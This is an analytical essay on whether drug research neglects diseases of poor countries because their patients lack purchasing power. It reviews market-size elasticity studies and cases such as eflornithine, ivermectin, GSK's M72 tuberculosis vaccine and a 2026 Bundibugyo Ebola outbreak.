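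### The 10/90 gap

In 1990 the Commission on Health Research for Development, an independent international group, estimated that the world had spent about $30 billion on health research in 1986 and that roughly 5 percent of it went to the health problems of developing countries. Those countries had 93 percent of the world's years of life lost to preventable early death. The Global Forum for Health Research, a foundation set up in 1998, turned this into the field's most famous figure, the "10/90 gap", which is the claim that less than 10 percent of research money goes to the conditions behind 90 percent of the world's disease.

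The slogan is doubtful for two reasons, and the less important one is that its data are old. Research spending has multiplied since 1986, and some of the growth is in countries that were then poor. Malan and colleagues, for instance, credit China with part of the recent rise in new drug names.

The greater problem is that the slogan makes the Commission's figure sound as if it described which diseases people have, when it described where sick people live. People in poor countries also get diabetes, cancer and heart disease. According to Malan and colleagues, noncommunicable diseases kill 17 million people under 70 each year, most of them in low- and middle-income countries, so a Boston laboratory that studies heart failure is also working on a health problem of poor countries. Diseases that are rare in rich countries make up a much smaller share of the total. On the estimate above, neglected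 diseases caused 10.5 percent of DALYs and all other infectious and parasitic diseases caused another 11.9 percent, together less than a quarter.

A defensible modern version of the 10/90 slogan would be that diseases causing about a tenth of the disease burden get a percent or two of the trials and new molecules. This is less striking, but the gap is similar in proportion, since the slogan implied a roughly tenfold shortfall.

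### Where the money goes

Research spending on neglected diseases came to $4.17 billion in 2023, according to the G-FINDER survey in Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). That was almost the same as in 2022 and nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak, and inflation accounted for much of the decline. The global health organisation PATH reports in *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026) that spending fell by nearly $97 million more in 2024, the third fall in a row, which would leave about $4.1 billion.

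HIV, tuberculosis and malaria received about two-thirds of the 2023 funding and 80 percent of what funders assigned to particular diseases. The other diseases on the survey's list therefore shared roughly $700 million, and the rest went to work that served several diseases. Sullivan's estimate that the 21 neglected tropical diseases received about $1 billion is too high, because he subtracts only HIV, tuberculosis and malaria from the total, and the remainder also covers pneumonia, typhoid, hepatitis and the multi-disease work. DNDi's *Research funding shortfalls threaten progress for neglected patients* (2022) puts funding for the diseases on WHO's list alone at $328 million in 2020, after four years of decline.

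Six diseases, including scabies, each received less than $2.5 million in research funding in 2023. Sullivan estimates that about 200 million people are infected with the scabies mite, and the newest skin treatment available in poorer countries is more than fifty years old. Funders spent nothing on research into trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. That may be easier to excuse than the low spending on scabies, since an effective antibiotic for trachoma already exists and health workers give it to whole districts.

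The big three are also underfunded, at least by the standard governments have set. Tuberculosis research received $806 million in 2023, and that September countries agreed at the United Nations on a target of $5 billion a year. Still, funding has grown a great deal. Trouiller's team estimated that in 1999 less than $70 million went to drug research on malaria, tuberculosis, leishmaniasis and sleeping sickness combined.

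Sullivan reports that the pharmaceutical industry invested well over $100 billion in research in 2024. The $4.17 billion for neglected diseases is not directly comparable, because most of it comes from governments and charities, whose other research spending is not in the industry figure. Companies themselves spent $623 million on neglected diseases in 2024, down from $824 million in 2018, according to G-FINDER data cited by Swissinfo. That is at most about 0.6 percent of the industry's research budget. Even if these diseases' share of the burden of disease has halved since 2004, it would still be eight times their share of the industry's research spending.

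### Other explanations for the gap

The mismatch is about the same size under every definition above, but poverty is only one of several possible causes.

Scientific difficulty could also explain why some diseases have few new products. Cohen and colleagues note that tuberculosis received about as much research funding as malaria in the 2000s, yet malaria got eleven new products and tuberculosis none. They thought longer development times might explain part of the difference. In 2007, funders spent $1.8 billion on HIV research aimed at developing countries, 64 percent of it on vaccines, and there is still no HIV vaccine. A lack of new products therefore doesn't prove that a disease has received little research funding.

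Research also moves away from diseases that rich people have. Heart disease is among the largest causes of ill health in high-income countries, where many people have it and most of them are insured. Heart drugs accounted for 22 percent of new drug names between 1973 and 1992, but new names for them have since become much rarer. Malan and colleagues suggest that existing treatments are cheap and work fairly well, so a new drug has little to improve on. The same could be true of some infections that affect poor people.

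Private companies did invest in neglected diseases. They paid for the clinical development of 38 of the 46 products that Cohen and colleagues found for 1975 to 1999. A list of approvals can't show whether those companies expected to profit from poor patients, from travellers and soldiers, or from a different use of the same compound.

Sleeping sickness has most of the features that might lead companies to neglect a disease. Its patients are poor and now very few, and the parasite eventually reaches the brain, which many drugs cannot enter. Almost any theory of neglect would therefore predict that companies neglect it.

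## Does research follow money? The market-size studies

Economists have tried to separate the effect of money from other possible causes of neglect by finding cases where the expected sales of some medicines changed, then checking whether research on them changed too. They usually report the result as an elasticity, here the percentage rise in new drugs or trials when the market grows by 1 percent.

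### Why sales figures alone can't answer the question

Diseases with high drug sales get more research, but this is weak evidence that sales attract research, because research also creates sales. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) quotes a newspaper report on gout, a painful joint disease. Gout medicines had sales of only $53.4 million in 2008, when the usual treatment was a generic pill that cost 10 to 50 cents. Ardea, a small company in San Diego, found by accident that an HIV drug it was developing might work against gout, and hoped to sell $1 billion of it a year. Had it succeeded, gout would have had both large sales and plenty of research, but the research would have come first.

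New drugs can also reduce sales, because competition lowers prices. A convincing study therefore needs a change in demand that research did not cause.

### Ageing, vaccine rules and Medicare

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn studied a change in market size that drug companies could not influence, the ageing of the American population. The large generation born after the Second World War was mostly under 30 in 1970 and middle-aged by the 1990s. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn used a household survey to work out what share of its income each age group spent on each of 33 categories of drugs. They held those shares fixed and multiplied them by each group's total income in every five-year period from 1970 to 2000. The result, which they call potential market size, could change only when the size or income of an age group changed.

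One study found that when a drug category's potential market grew by 1 percent, US Food and Drug Administration approvals of new non-generic drugs in that category rose by about 4 percent, and approvals of drugs with a new active ingredient rose by 4 to 6 percent. Including generic copies, approvals rose by about 6 percent.

The elasticity of 4 refers to potential market size. In separate data, Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1 percent rise in potential market size went with a rise of about 4 percent in actual market size, because spending per person also grew. New drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to actual sales, an elasticity of about 1, which is much less surprising than 4. This conversion is rough, since some of the extra spending was probably on the new drugs themselves.

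The model behind the study is close to the thesis about purchasing power. In simplified notation,

new drugs per year = δ × π − r, or zero if that is negative,

where π is the yearly profit from owning the best drug for a disease, δ is the rate at which a dollar of research produces a new drug, and r is the interest rate. Profit is proportional to the total income of the people who need the drug. Two diseases that are equally hard to study will therefore get the same research if their patients have the same total income, even if one has a thousand times as many patients. If that income is low enough, the disease gets no research at all.

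In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), the economist Amy Finkelstein studied three sudden changes in US policy that were meant to get more people vaccinated but also made vaccines for six diseases more profitable. In 1986 Congress set up a fund that protected makers of certain childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 federal health authorities recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for elderly and disabled Americans, began to pay for flu shots. Finkelstein compared these six diseases with others whose vaccines the policies did not affect.

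New clinical trials for the affected vaccines rose 2.5-fold, starting about a year after each policy. After seven years, regulators were approving 0.3 to 0.4 more vaccines a year for each affected disease. Each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led to about 6 cents of extra yearly investment.

Finkelstein found no clear increase in patents or animal testing, though her data on both were weaker. She thinks clinical trials rose quickly because companies already had workable vaccines that they had set aside, and people in the industry told her that firms routinely drop projects after animal tests if they see no commercial prospect. This limits how far her result applies to neglected diseases, because all six diseases she studied already had vaccines, whereas a company that suddenly expected sales from a long-neglected disease might have nothing ready to test.

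More research did not always improve health. The existing hepatitis B vaccines already worked about 95 percent of the time, so Finkelstein counts the extra $20 million a year spent on new ones as waste. Flu vaccines had more room to improve, and she values the gain from a better one at more than $4 billion a year.

A third opportunity came in 2003, when Congress added a drug benefit, Part D, to Medicare, which until then had paid for few medicines that patients took at home. In *Market Size and Innovation* (2013), Blume-Kohout and Sood asked whether research grew faster for the types of drug that Medicare patients use most. According to excerpts in Healthcare Economist's *How reimbursement affects innovation* (2017), the number of drugs entering the first phase of human trials was 27 percent above trend in 2004–2005 and a little over 50 percent above it by 2008–2010. Approvals also rose from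 2008, with an elasticity of about 2.8. A drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from first research to approval, so most of those approved so soon must have been in development before the law passed.

Their earlier working paper, *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D* (2008), found that research on cancer and lung drugs, many of which Medicare already covered, responded less than research on other drugs with a similar share of Medicare patients, as one would expect if the new money was the cause. It also found that late-stage trials fell below their earlier trend in categories where Medicare patients filled a fifth of prescriptions or fewer. Companies may have moved money or staff to more profitable work, as in the ranking test. This is only one result from a working paper, but it is among the few signs that richer demand in one place can reduce research elsewhere.

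Later findings on Part D are more mixed. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* (2026), which compares pharmaceutical innovation with innovation in other industries, finds no reliable change between 2002 and 2005 but a rise between 2004 and 2007. After that, the financial crisis makes the figures too noisy to interpret. Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla found that biotechnology companies did respond to Part D, but mostly with products for diseases that already had several treatments. They found no increase in products for rare diseases or in products that regulators had chosen for faster review.

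### A much lower estimate

Dubois and colleagues used sales data from 14 countries for 1997 to 2007. Most were rich, but they included Brazil, China, Mexico and Turkey. For each class of drugs, they counted new chemical entities in four-year periods and estimated how much revenue those drugs would earn over their lifetimes. To avoid the circularity, they used only the part of revenue they could predict from population, deaths from the relevant diseases and national income.

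Their preferred elasticity was 0.23, and the version published in 2015 has the same figure. Their other specifications gave elasticities from 0.03 to 0.32. At 0.23, doubling a market brings about 17 percent more new drugs. They calculate that one additional drug requires about $2.5 billion in extra lifetime revenue, equivalent to about $203 million a year for 20 years. They compared this with accounting estimates of the time, which put the cost of developing a drug at $800 million to $1 billion. Since production, distribution and marketing take about half of revenue, a company would need $1.6 billion to $2 billion in sales to break even, not far below their estimate.

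| Study | Source of the change in demand | What the authors counted | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Ageing of the US population, 1970–2000 | New non-generic drugs | About 4 for potential market size, or about 1 for actual sales |
| Finkelstein | US vaccine policies of 1986, 1991 and 1993 | New vaccines | 2.75, as Dubois and colleagues report it |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Medicare's drug benefit | Drug approvals from 2008 | About 2.8 |
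| Dubois and colleagues | Population, deaths and income in 14 countries | New chemical entities | 0.23 |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the studies measure. Acemoglu and Linn's estimate of 4 refers to potential market size, and it shrinks to about 1 on the scale that Dubois and colleagues use. The two policy studies cover the years just after a sudden change, when companies could finish projects they had already begun, which can raise output quickly but only temporarily. Both also cover the United States, where profit margins on drugs are higher than elsewhere, so the same growth in sales may attract more research. Dubois and colleagues add that the number of trials can rise while the share that lead to a useful drug falls. They put most other estimates for new drugs at around 0.5. For the long-run response to actual sales, a range of 0.2 to 1 seems reasonable.

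An elasticity below one means that each additional drug requires more revenue as a market grows. Dubois and colleagues suggest this happens because rival drugs drive down one another's prices, companies duplicate one another's research, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made. They illustrate the effect of competition with a simple model in which the number of drugs is proportional to the square root of the number of potential patients, so four times as many patients would attract only twice as many drugs.

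This somewhat weakens the claim that markets respond to needs in proportion to the money behind them. If research rose in proportion to sales, a disease with a hundredth of the money would get a hundredth of the new drugs. At an elasticity of 0.23, it would get about a third as many, so a poor patient's dollar would attract much more research than a rich patient's. Neglected diseases have received far fewer new drugs than that, but they may fall outside the range the estimate covers. Dubois and colleagues could calculate revenue only for classes and periods in which at least one new drug appeared, so their data provide little evidence about markets too small to attract any.

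### More patients at low prices

Medicare's new drug benefit, Part D, brought in patients and paid well for their drugs. Medicaid, which insures poor Americans, paid much less. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act provided federal money to open Medicaid to most adults with incomes below 138 percent of the poverty line, and more than 12 million people became eligible. In *Which Markets (Don't) Drive Pharmaceutical Innovation?*, Garthwaite, Sachs and Stern (2021) estimate that the number of prescriptions grew by about as much as it had under Part D. Using records of almost 58,000 US trials that began between 2004 and 2016, they found no rise in research on the illnesses of the newly insured at any stage of testing.

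They think the likely reason is price. Federal rules entitle Medicaid to large discounts, and for the best-selling drugs of 2017 it paid on average 35 percent of what Medicare paid. For a quarter of those drugs it paid between zero and 5 percent. If they are right, the comparison comes close to a controlled test of the thesis, since similar numbers of extra prescriptions had different effects on research depending on how much money they brought in.

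Still, Medicaid spent $29 billion on retail drugs in 2017, and the expansion must have added some revenue. If trials rise in proportion to revenue, the expansion would have led to a small increase, which the study could have missed. Companies also had reasons to doubt that the new market would appear, because the Supreme Court let states opt out of the expansion in 2012 and only 27 states had joined by 2014.

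### Burden and patents in poor countries

In *Pharmaceutical innovation and the burden of disease in developing and developed countries* (2005), Frank Lichtenberg, an economist at Columbia University, tested the difference between rich and poor countries more directly. He compared the DALYs each disease caused in each region in 2001 with the number of drugs companies had developed for it. Diseases with a heavier burden in developed countries had more drugs, but a heavier burden in developing countries made no difference. Dubois and colleagues report that he estimated a 1.3 percent rise in worldwide drug launches for each 1 percent rise in DALYs.

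This comparison doesn't use an outside change in demand, so it has the circularity problem. But good drugs reduce the burden of the diseases they treat mostly in rich countries, where patients can get them, and that would hide a link between burden and drugs there rather than create one. Patchy health records in poor countries are a greater worry, because errors in the burden figures would tend to make a real link look weaker.

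Many poor countries had weak patent protection, which might have held back research more than their patients' lack of money did. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, made it possible to test this because it required member countries to protect drug patents, and they complied at different times. In a 2012 study, Margaret Kyle and Anita McGahan examined whether clinical trials for a disease increased after countries where it was common adopted patents. According to their abstract, reprinted by Healthcare Economist, research increased when high-income countries adopted patents but not when developing countries did. They concluded that for diseases found mainly in the poorest countries, other ways of paying for research may work better than patents.

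The result fits the point in the 2001 Sachs report that a patent is worth little without buyers. But companies may also have doubted that governments would enforce the new patents, and some of the countries had introduced them only recently.

### When a poor population gets richer

If lack of money causes neglect, research should pick up when a poor population becomes richer or gains insurance. China offers some evidence. In 2003 its government began the New Cooperative Medical Scheme, a subsidised insurance programme for rural people. *Comparative study on government subsidy models for competitive drug supply chains* (2025) summarises a study by Zhang and Nie, who found that the scheme led Chinese drug companies to develop more new technology for the diseases it covered. The patients were poorer than those in the American studies, and companies in their own country did the research. But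 the scheme combined villagers' contributions with public money, so it shows the effect of insurance more than the effect of rising incomes. The diseases it covered were also not necessarily neglected.

India would be a better test, because its incomes have risen a great deal and it still has more tuberculosis than any other country. No comparable study of India seems to exist. Dubois and colleagues had to drop their Indian sales data because it did not distinguish branded drugs from others.

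The effect of economic growth would be hard to see even with good data, because getting richer often removes a disease before it creates a market for a drug. Better housing, drains and clinics reduce infections, and governments with more revenue can afford to control mosquitoes. The World Health Organization certified China free of malaria in 2021. By the time a country can pay for new malaria drugs, it may have few malaria patients, and its companies will have more reason to work on diabetes and cancer.

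### How much of the mismatch could money explain?

In Pedrique's count, neglected diseases caused about 10 percent of the disease burden but got 1.2 percent of new chemical entities. Relative to the burden they caused, all other diseases got roughly nine times as many.

Nobody has measured the corresponding gap in money. Boutayeb's figures for public drug spending imply a gap of about 40 to 1 between rich countries and sub-Saharan Africa. The figures for total health spending in the 2001 Sachs report imply a gap of about 170 to 1 between rich countries and the least-developed countries. Both ratios probably overstate the gap per unit of burden, because many people with heart disease or cancer also live in poor countries. The table uses three elasticities from the plausible range.

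| Elasticity | Expected gap in new drugs if the gap in money is 40 to 1 | If it is 170 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 2.3 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 1 | 40 to 1 | 170 to 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, differences in money would account for most or all of the ninefold gap. At 1, they would predict a much wider gap than the one observed. That elasticity could still be right, because donors and governments paid for many of the drugs for neglected diseases, and the gap would have been wider without them. At 0.23, money would explain a gap of only two or three to one, and difficult science, cheap existing treatments or something else would have to explain the rest.

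But the calculation assumes that research declines smoothly as a market shrinks, and at the bottom it probably doesn't. If a company needs $203 million a year for 20 years to justify one more drug, a disease with a million paying patients a year must bring in $203 from each of them. If those patients can pay only $5 each, about a fortieth of that, the company will not develop the drug at all. Acemoglu and Linn's model also has a minimum market size, below which research can disappear even if it responds only weakly to market size above that point. So money could explain most of the mismatch even if the low estimate is right, but the estimate can't confirm this, because these studies measured how research responds to changes in markets that already existed.

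## Cases that separate money from patient numbers and from science

The market-size studies don't establish what happens to a disease whose patients can pay almost nothing. Historical cases are rougher evidence, but a few resemble experiments because the money available for a treatment changed while the disease stayed the same.

### The rival explanations

Neglect has three main possible explanations other than patients' lack of money. The science may be harder, so that extra research money would produce few new drugs. There may be too few patients to repay the cost of the research. Or health systems in poor countries may have too few clinics, nurses and refrigerators to get a new drug to the people who need it. If any one of these were the whole explanation, a rich population with the same disease would go without too.

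The science can be hard. *Challenges in drug discovery targeting TriTryp diseases with an emphasis on leishmaniasis* (Alcântara, Ferreira and colleagues, 2018) describes obstacles that would slow a well-funded laboratory. Leishmania parasites multiply inside macrophages, the immune cells that normally destroy invaders. Several species infect people, and a drug that works against one may fail against another. For Chagas disease, the antifungal posaconazole raised high hopes by working well in mice, but in human trials it failed more often than benznidazole, the old drug it was meant to replace. The mice may have represented an earlier stage of the infection, and the parasites that survive for years in human tissue may be harder to kill.

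The same review describes delays caused by how the research is funded. Academic laboratories do much of the early work, mostly separately and without a central record of failures, so they repeatedly test the same collections of compounds. A company that expected to profit from a drug would have good reason to prevent this duplication.

### Rare diseases in rich countries

The United States passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983 because companies had developed very few drugs for rare diseases. The Act gave them seven years of exclusive sales for the approved use and a tax credit worth half the cost of clinical trials, which Congress has since cut to a quarter. A disease qualifies if fewer than 200,000 Americans have it. In 2023 Lewis Fermaglich and Kathleen Miller of the FDA counted 882 orphan designations that had led to an approval by the end of 2022, covering 392 rare diseases.

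Some of these diseases have fewer patients than sleeping sickness. In Gaucher disease, an inherited lack of one enzyme lets fat build up in the spleen, liver and bones. In 2008 Genzyme sold about $1.2 billion of its enzyme treatment, Cerezyme, to fewer than 6,000 patients, at roughly $200,000 a year each. In 1998 countries reported almost 40,000 cases of sleeping sickness to WHO, which thought another 300,000 people had it but were undiagnosed. Dubois and colleagues estimate that a company needs to bring in $203 million a year for one more drug, which would have been only about $5,000 each from the reported patients alone. Gaucher patients and their insurers could pay forty times that, but a farming household in Congo could not pay even a small part of it.

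The comparison between rare and neglected diseases isn't perfect. A Gaucher patient needs infusions for life, while a sleeping sickness patient needs one cure. Many rare diseases also come from a fault in a single gene, which gives researchers an obvious target. And companies can qualify for rare-disease incentives by dividing a common cancer into small subtypes.

In a 2008 study, the economist Wesley Yin tracked new clinical trials for a large set of rare diseases to test the effect of the Orphan Drug Act. Trials for the more common of these diseases increased strongly and stayed higher, while trials for the rarest rose only temporarily. Yin's explanation was that a tax credit lowers the cost of research but doesn't increase sales, so it helps least where sales would be smallest. About 7,000 rare diseases are known, and most still have no approved treatment.

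Having few patients therefore does discourage drug development, even in rich countries, but a high enough price can overcome this. The Orphan Drug Act also covers tropical diseases, since hardly any Americans have them. But exclusive sales rights, like patents, are worth little without buyers, as in the case of a cure for sleeping sickness that received orphan status.

### Eflornithine

Chemists at the American company Merrell developed eflornithine in the 1970s as a possible cancer drug. It did poorly against cancer, but in 1980 Cyrus Bacchi, a parasitologist in New York, and his colleagues reported that it cured mice infected with trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. In trials it brought patients out of comas and became known as the "resurrection drug". It works against the West and Central African form of the disease, which accounts for the great majority of cases.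 The FDA approved it in 1990.

Around 1995 the manufacturer stopped making eflornithine. Cases of sleeping sickness were rising at the time, and the main alternative for patients whose brains were infected was melarsoprol, a toxic arsenic compound. WHO and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) looked for another producer while the remaining stock ran down.

In 2000 eflornithine returned to the American market as Vaniqa, a cream from Bristol-Myers Squibb and Gillette that slows the growth of women's facial hair. The drug's return and MSF's publicity about it embarrassed the companies involved. In 2001 Aventis, the successor to the original manufacturer, agreed to supply eflornithine and two other sleeping sickness drugs through WHO, as part of a five-year commitment worth $25 million.

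Scientific difficulty can't explain this gap in supply, because the drug already existed and regulators had approved it. Patient numbers are a weak explanation. Women who wanted to remove facial hair far outnumbered people with sleeping sickness, but in the same years Genzyme was building a billion-dollar business on a few thousand patients.

The difficulty of delivering eflornithine is a better objection. A course took 56 intravenous infusions over two weeks, which was hard for a rural hospital with few nurses to provide, and the drug had to be shipped with boxes of sterile fluid. Companies could reasonably doubt that many patients would ever get it. But MSF's teams did treat people with it, and later research made delivery easier. Combining it with nifurtimox, an old Chagas drug, cut the number of infusions to 14 over a week. Alcântara and colleagues describe a Ugandan trial in which the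 combination was shorter and cheaper to give than eflornithine alone. DNDi, Uganda's government and a United Nations research programme paid for the trial. Delivery was therefore partly a research problem that companies had no financial interest in solving.

### Drugs for animals and soldiers

In 1999 Bernard Pécoul of MSF and his colleagues published a study of where drugs for tropical diseases had come from. They found 13 new chemical entities for these diseases between 1975 and 1997. Five came from veterinary research, two came from military research, and two were new versions of old drugs. The pharmaceutical industry had produced the other four through its own research on human medicines, and one of those, eflornithine, was a failed cancer drug.

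Ivermectin, the drug for river blindness, is the best known of the veterinary five. The Japanese microbiologist Satoshi Ōmura isolated the soil microbe that makes its parent compound. William Campbell's team at the American company Merck then found that the compound killed worms in animals. Merck began selling ivermectin for livestock in 1981, the same year doctors first tested it on river blindness patients in Senegal. France approved it for people in 1987, and Merck has given it away for river blindness ever since.

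Millions of people had river blindness, so a shortage of patients can't explain why research on the disease had produced so little. Killing parasitic worms was also scientifically possible, since Merck had done it for cattle, whose owners could pay. Distribution was possible too, as health workers and village volunteers have since delivered the river blindness drug ivermectin on a huge scale in some of the poorest places in Africa.

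One weakness of this case is that veterinary drugs cost less to develop than human drugs, partly because researchers can test them directly on the animals they are meant for. A worm drug for cattle could therefore be worth developing even if its sales would not cover the cost of developing a human drug. But once the veterinary drug exists, much of the work has been done. Al-Obaidi, Krome and colleagues (2022), in *Drugs for neglected tropical diseases*, note that regulators set very similar requirements for human and veterinary products in manufacturing and in studies before human trials, which makes the move to human use much cheaper. Even so, the move can be slow when there is no one to pay for it. Moxidectin, another veterinary worm drug, was not approved for river blindness until 2018, and a non-profit company had to register it.

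The two military drugs in Pécoul's count, mefloquine and halofantrine, were for malaria. American troops in Vietnam were catching strains that resisted chloroquine, then the standard drug, and in 1963 the US Army began a search for replacements. Scientists at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research tested more than 250,000 compounds. The most successful, mefloquine, won FDA approval in 1989. North Vietnam's soldiers faced the same problem, and in 1967 China began a secret programme, Project 523, to help them. Its scientists found artemisinin, the basis of most malaria treatment today.

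Malaria killed very large numbers of African children before, during and after the war, and the parasite's biology was as difficult for army laboratories as for any others. But in the 1960s, two governments needed healthy soldiers and had the money to look for a cure. The armies were not a typical market, because they paid for research directly instead of relying on sales. Their drugs are evidence that research follows the priorities of whoever can pay, but only indirect evidence about companies. The armies also chose drugs to suit soldiers, and a drug that protects a healthy young man for a year's posting is not necessarily the one a sick two-year-old needs.

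### One company and two vaccines

Tuberculosis killed about 1.25 million people in 2023. The only licensed vaccine against it, BCG, dates from 1921 and protects adults poorly. GSK spent years on a candidate called M72, which it combined with an adjuvant, a substance that strengthens the immune system's response. Shingrix, GSK's vaccine against shingles, contains the same adjuvant ingredients at a higher dose. Shingles is a painful rash that mostly affects older people. The FDA approved Shingrix in 2017, and its sales passed £3 billion in 2023.

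In 2018 GSK and its partners reported that the vaccine candidate M72 had roughly halved the rate of tuberculosis in a trial of about 3,500 infected but healthy adults in Kenya, South Africa and Zambia. No candidate had done as well in adults for decades. In 2020 GSK licensed M72 to a research institute that the Gates Foundation funds, rather than run the large final trial itself. That trial began in 2024, with about $550 million from the foundation and Wellcome, a British medical charity.

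The American news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that GSK had held M72 back while it concentrated on more profitable vaccines, especially Shingrix, and that it kept control of the adjuvant. GSK denied that its commitment to global health had weakened. It said it could not do everything and now saw its role as early development, with others running the final trials and making the product.

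The same company developed Shingrix and M72 using some of the same technology, and tuberculosis has far more patients in need than shingles. But the science behind M72 was less certain. It prevented about half of tuberculosis cases, while Shingrix prevented more than 90 percent of shingles cases in its main trials, so a final trial of M72 carried a greater risk of failure. M72 would also have been harder to deliver, because health systems in poor countries routinely vaccinate babies but rarely adults.

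GSK's reply is partly an argument about money. The company had a plausible vaccine when it stopped, and by saying it can't do everything, it is saying that it ranks its projects. It may have ranked M72 below Shingrix even if M72 would have covered its own costs. Outsiders can't tell whether M72 would have, because they don't know what sales GSK expected.

### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

Several related viruses cause Ebola disease, a severe and often fatal illness that spreads through contact with body fluids. The Zaire virus, discovered in 1976, has caused most outbreaks. Merck's Ervebo, the only vaccine licensed for use during outbreaks, targets that virus alone. Scientists identified the Bundibugyo virus in western Uganda in 2007, but there was still no licensed vaccine or treatment for it when the Democratic Republic of Congo declared a Bundibugyo outbreak on 15 May 2026.

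By 6 June Congo had 515 confirmed Ebola cases and 91 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). WHO counted 5,794 cases and 2,786 deaths by 26 August, and its latest notice, for 17 November, lists 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths. Congo's own count for 29 November was 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). That makes this the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, after the West African one of 2014 to 2016. The true numbers may be much higher, because fighting in the east prevents health workers from following many patients. Travellers have carried the virus to Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria.

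A candidate vaccine had existed for 15 years, and its history begins with Ervebo, an Ebola vaccine that came out of military research. The virologist Thomas Geisbert told National Geographic's *Ebola : pourquoi les vaccins existants peinent à enrayer l’épidémie en RDC* that the US Army asked him and his colleagues for a defence against Ebola in the 1990s because the Soviet Union had tried to turn such viruses into weapons. Army funding increased after the September 2001 attacks. Ervebo uses a harmless livestock virus altered to carry a surface protein from Ebola. In 2003 the researchers found that one injection protected monkeys.

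Geisbert recalled that there was no global market for an Ebola vaccine, in *The Most Promising Ebola Vaccine Has Been Sitting on the Shelf*, a *WIRED* article of June 2026. A Canadian government laboratory had made vaccine doses pure enough for people, but by April 2014, with Ebola spreading across West Africa, nobody had tested them in a human trial and no major company was interested, according to *Against all odds* by IAVI, a non-profit vaccine developer. The epidemic infected about 28,600 people. Merck took on the vaccine, researchers showed in Guinea in 2015 that it worked, and the FDA approved it in 2019.

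Geisbert's team made a Bundibugyo version in 2011. In its main test, the three vaccinated monkeys stayed healthy, while two-thirds of the unvaccinated ones died. In a 2023 study, it protected most monkeys even when they received it 20 to 30 minutes after infection. The vaccine then stayed in the laboratory. Courtney Woolsey, who led the 2023 study, told *WIRED* this was because researchers weren't expecting that virus, which had also been less deadly than Zaire, and because funding is hard to find for vaccines that make nobody money.

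At the start of the outbreak, therefore, no Bundibugyo vaccine was available in a form pure enough for people, according to IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock*. In May, WHO's advisers thought Geisbert's vaccine was the most promising but would need seven to nine months before an efficacy trial could begin. They expected a rival from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India to be ready in two to three months, according to a WHO statement carried by allAfrica. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, promised money within weeks. The Oxford vaccine took six months. The first volunteers received it in the Congolese city of Bunia on 30 November, in a trial that had been testing Ervebo since October, according to Epicentre's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing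 in DRC* (2026). A Moderna vaccine is due to join the trial. WHO hopes for the first results on the Oxford vaccine in January 2027, according to VIDAL's *Ebola*.

Ervebo may help against Bundibugyo, but nobody knows how much. In a small experiment, three of four monkeys given a similar vaccine against the Zaire species survived infection with Bundibugyo. One in four might have survived without the vaccine, and Geisbert guessed that protection might be about 50 percent (Tirrell, 2026, *DRC is no stranger to Ebola outbreaks*).

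### Would a Western outbreak have produced a vaccine?

Jean Kaseya, who directs the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), blames the lack of a Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine on indifference. On 22 October he told a Nigerian television programme that a vaccine would already be available "if this outbreak was in Western countries", according to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Blames Global Neglect for Lack of Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccine* (2026). He said outside partners had treated Bundibugyo as an African issue.

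Taken literally, the claim that an outbreak in Europe would have produced a finished vaccine by October is probably wrong. Five months had passed since Congo declared the Bundibugyo outbreak, and even Covid-19, with almost unlimited money, had no authorised vaccine in Europe or the United States five months after it appeared. The large American trials of Covid vaccines began in late July 2020, about six and a half months after scientists published the virus's genome. The Oxford vaccine for Bundibugyo entered its efficacy trial six and a half months after the declaration, though that trial was far smaller, with 200 volunteers in its first stage in Bunia against about 30,000 in each Covid trial.

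Kaseya's argument is stronger if it is about the 19 years before 2026. The rival view is that nobody could have known in those years that Bundibugyo would matter. The virus had caused only two outbreaks, in 2007 and 2012. Tirrell gives 131 reported cases for the first and 38 confirmed cases for the second. A table in *Infection Ebola*, which seems to count more loosely, gives 149 and 57. By either count, fewer than 210 people are known to have caught it before 2026. Geisbert had left it out of his early work because he considered it the virus least likely to return, and he told *WIRED* that "we guessed wrong."

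Leonie Mayer, who studies Ebola vaccines in Hamburg, made the case for this view to Deutsche Welle (allAfrica, *Ebola*, 2026). She said that nobody can develop vaccines in advance against every possible germ, and that many researchers thought the related Sudan virus was the more likely threat. Work on a Sudan vaccine is further along. She also said that researchers can confirm only during an outbreak that a vaccine works. But she thought a Bundibugyo vaccine should be "relatively straightforward" to develop, because Ebola viruses change little compared with influenza or HIV, and said that developers could have done the animal work beforehand.

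Rich countries sometimes lack vaccines for diseases with unpredictable outbreaks. West Nile virus has killed more than 2,700 Americans since it reached New York in 1999, and there is still no licensed vaccine for people, although vets have had several for horses for two decades. Cases vary between years and states, which makes trials difficult and sales uncertain. Companies might well also have had no interest in a virus that infected about 200 Europeans or Americans in 19 years.

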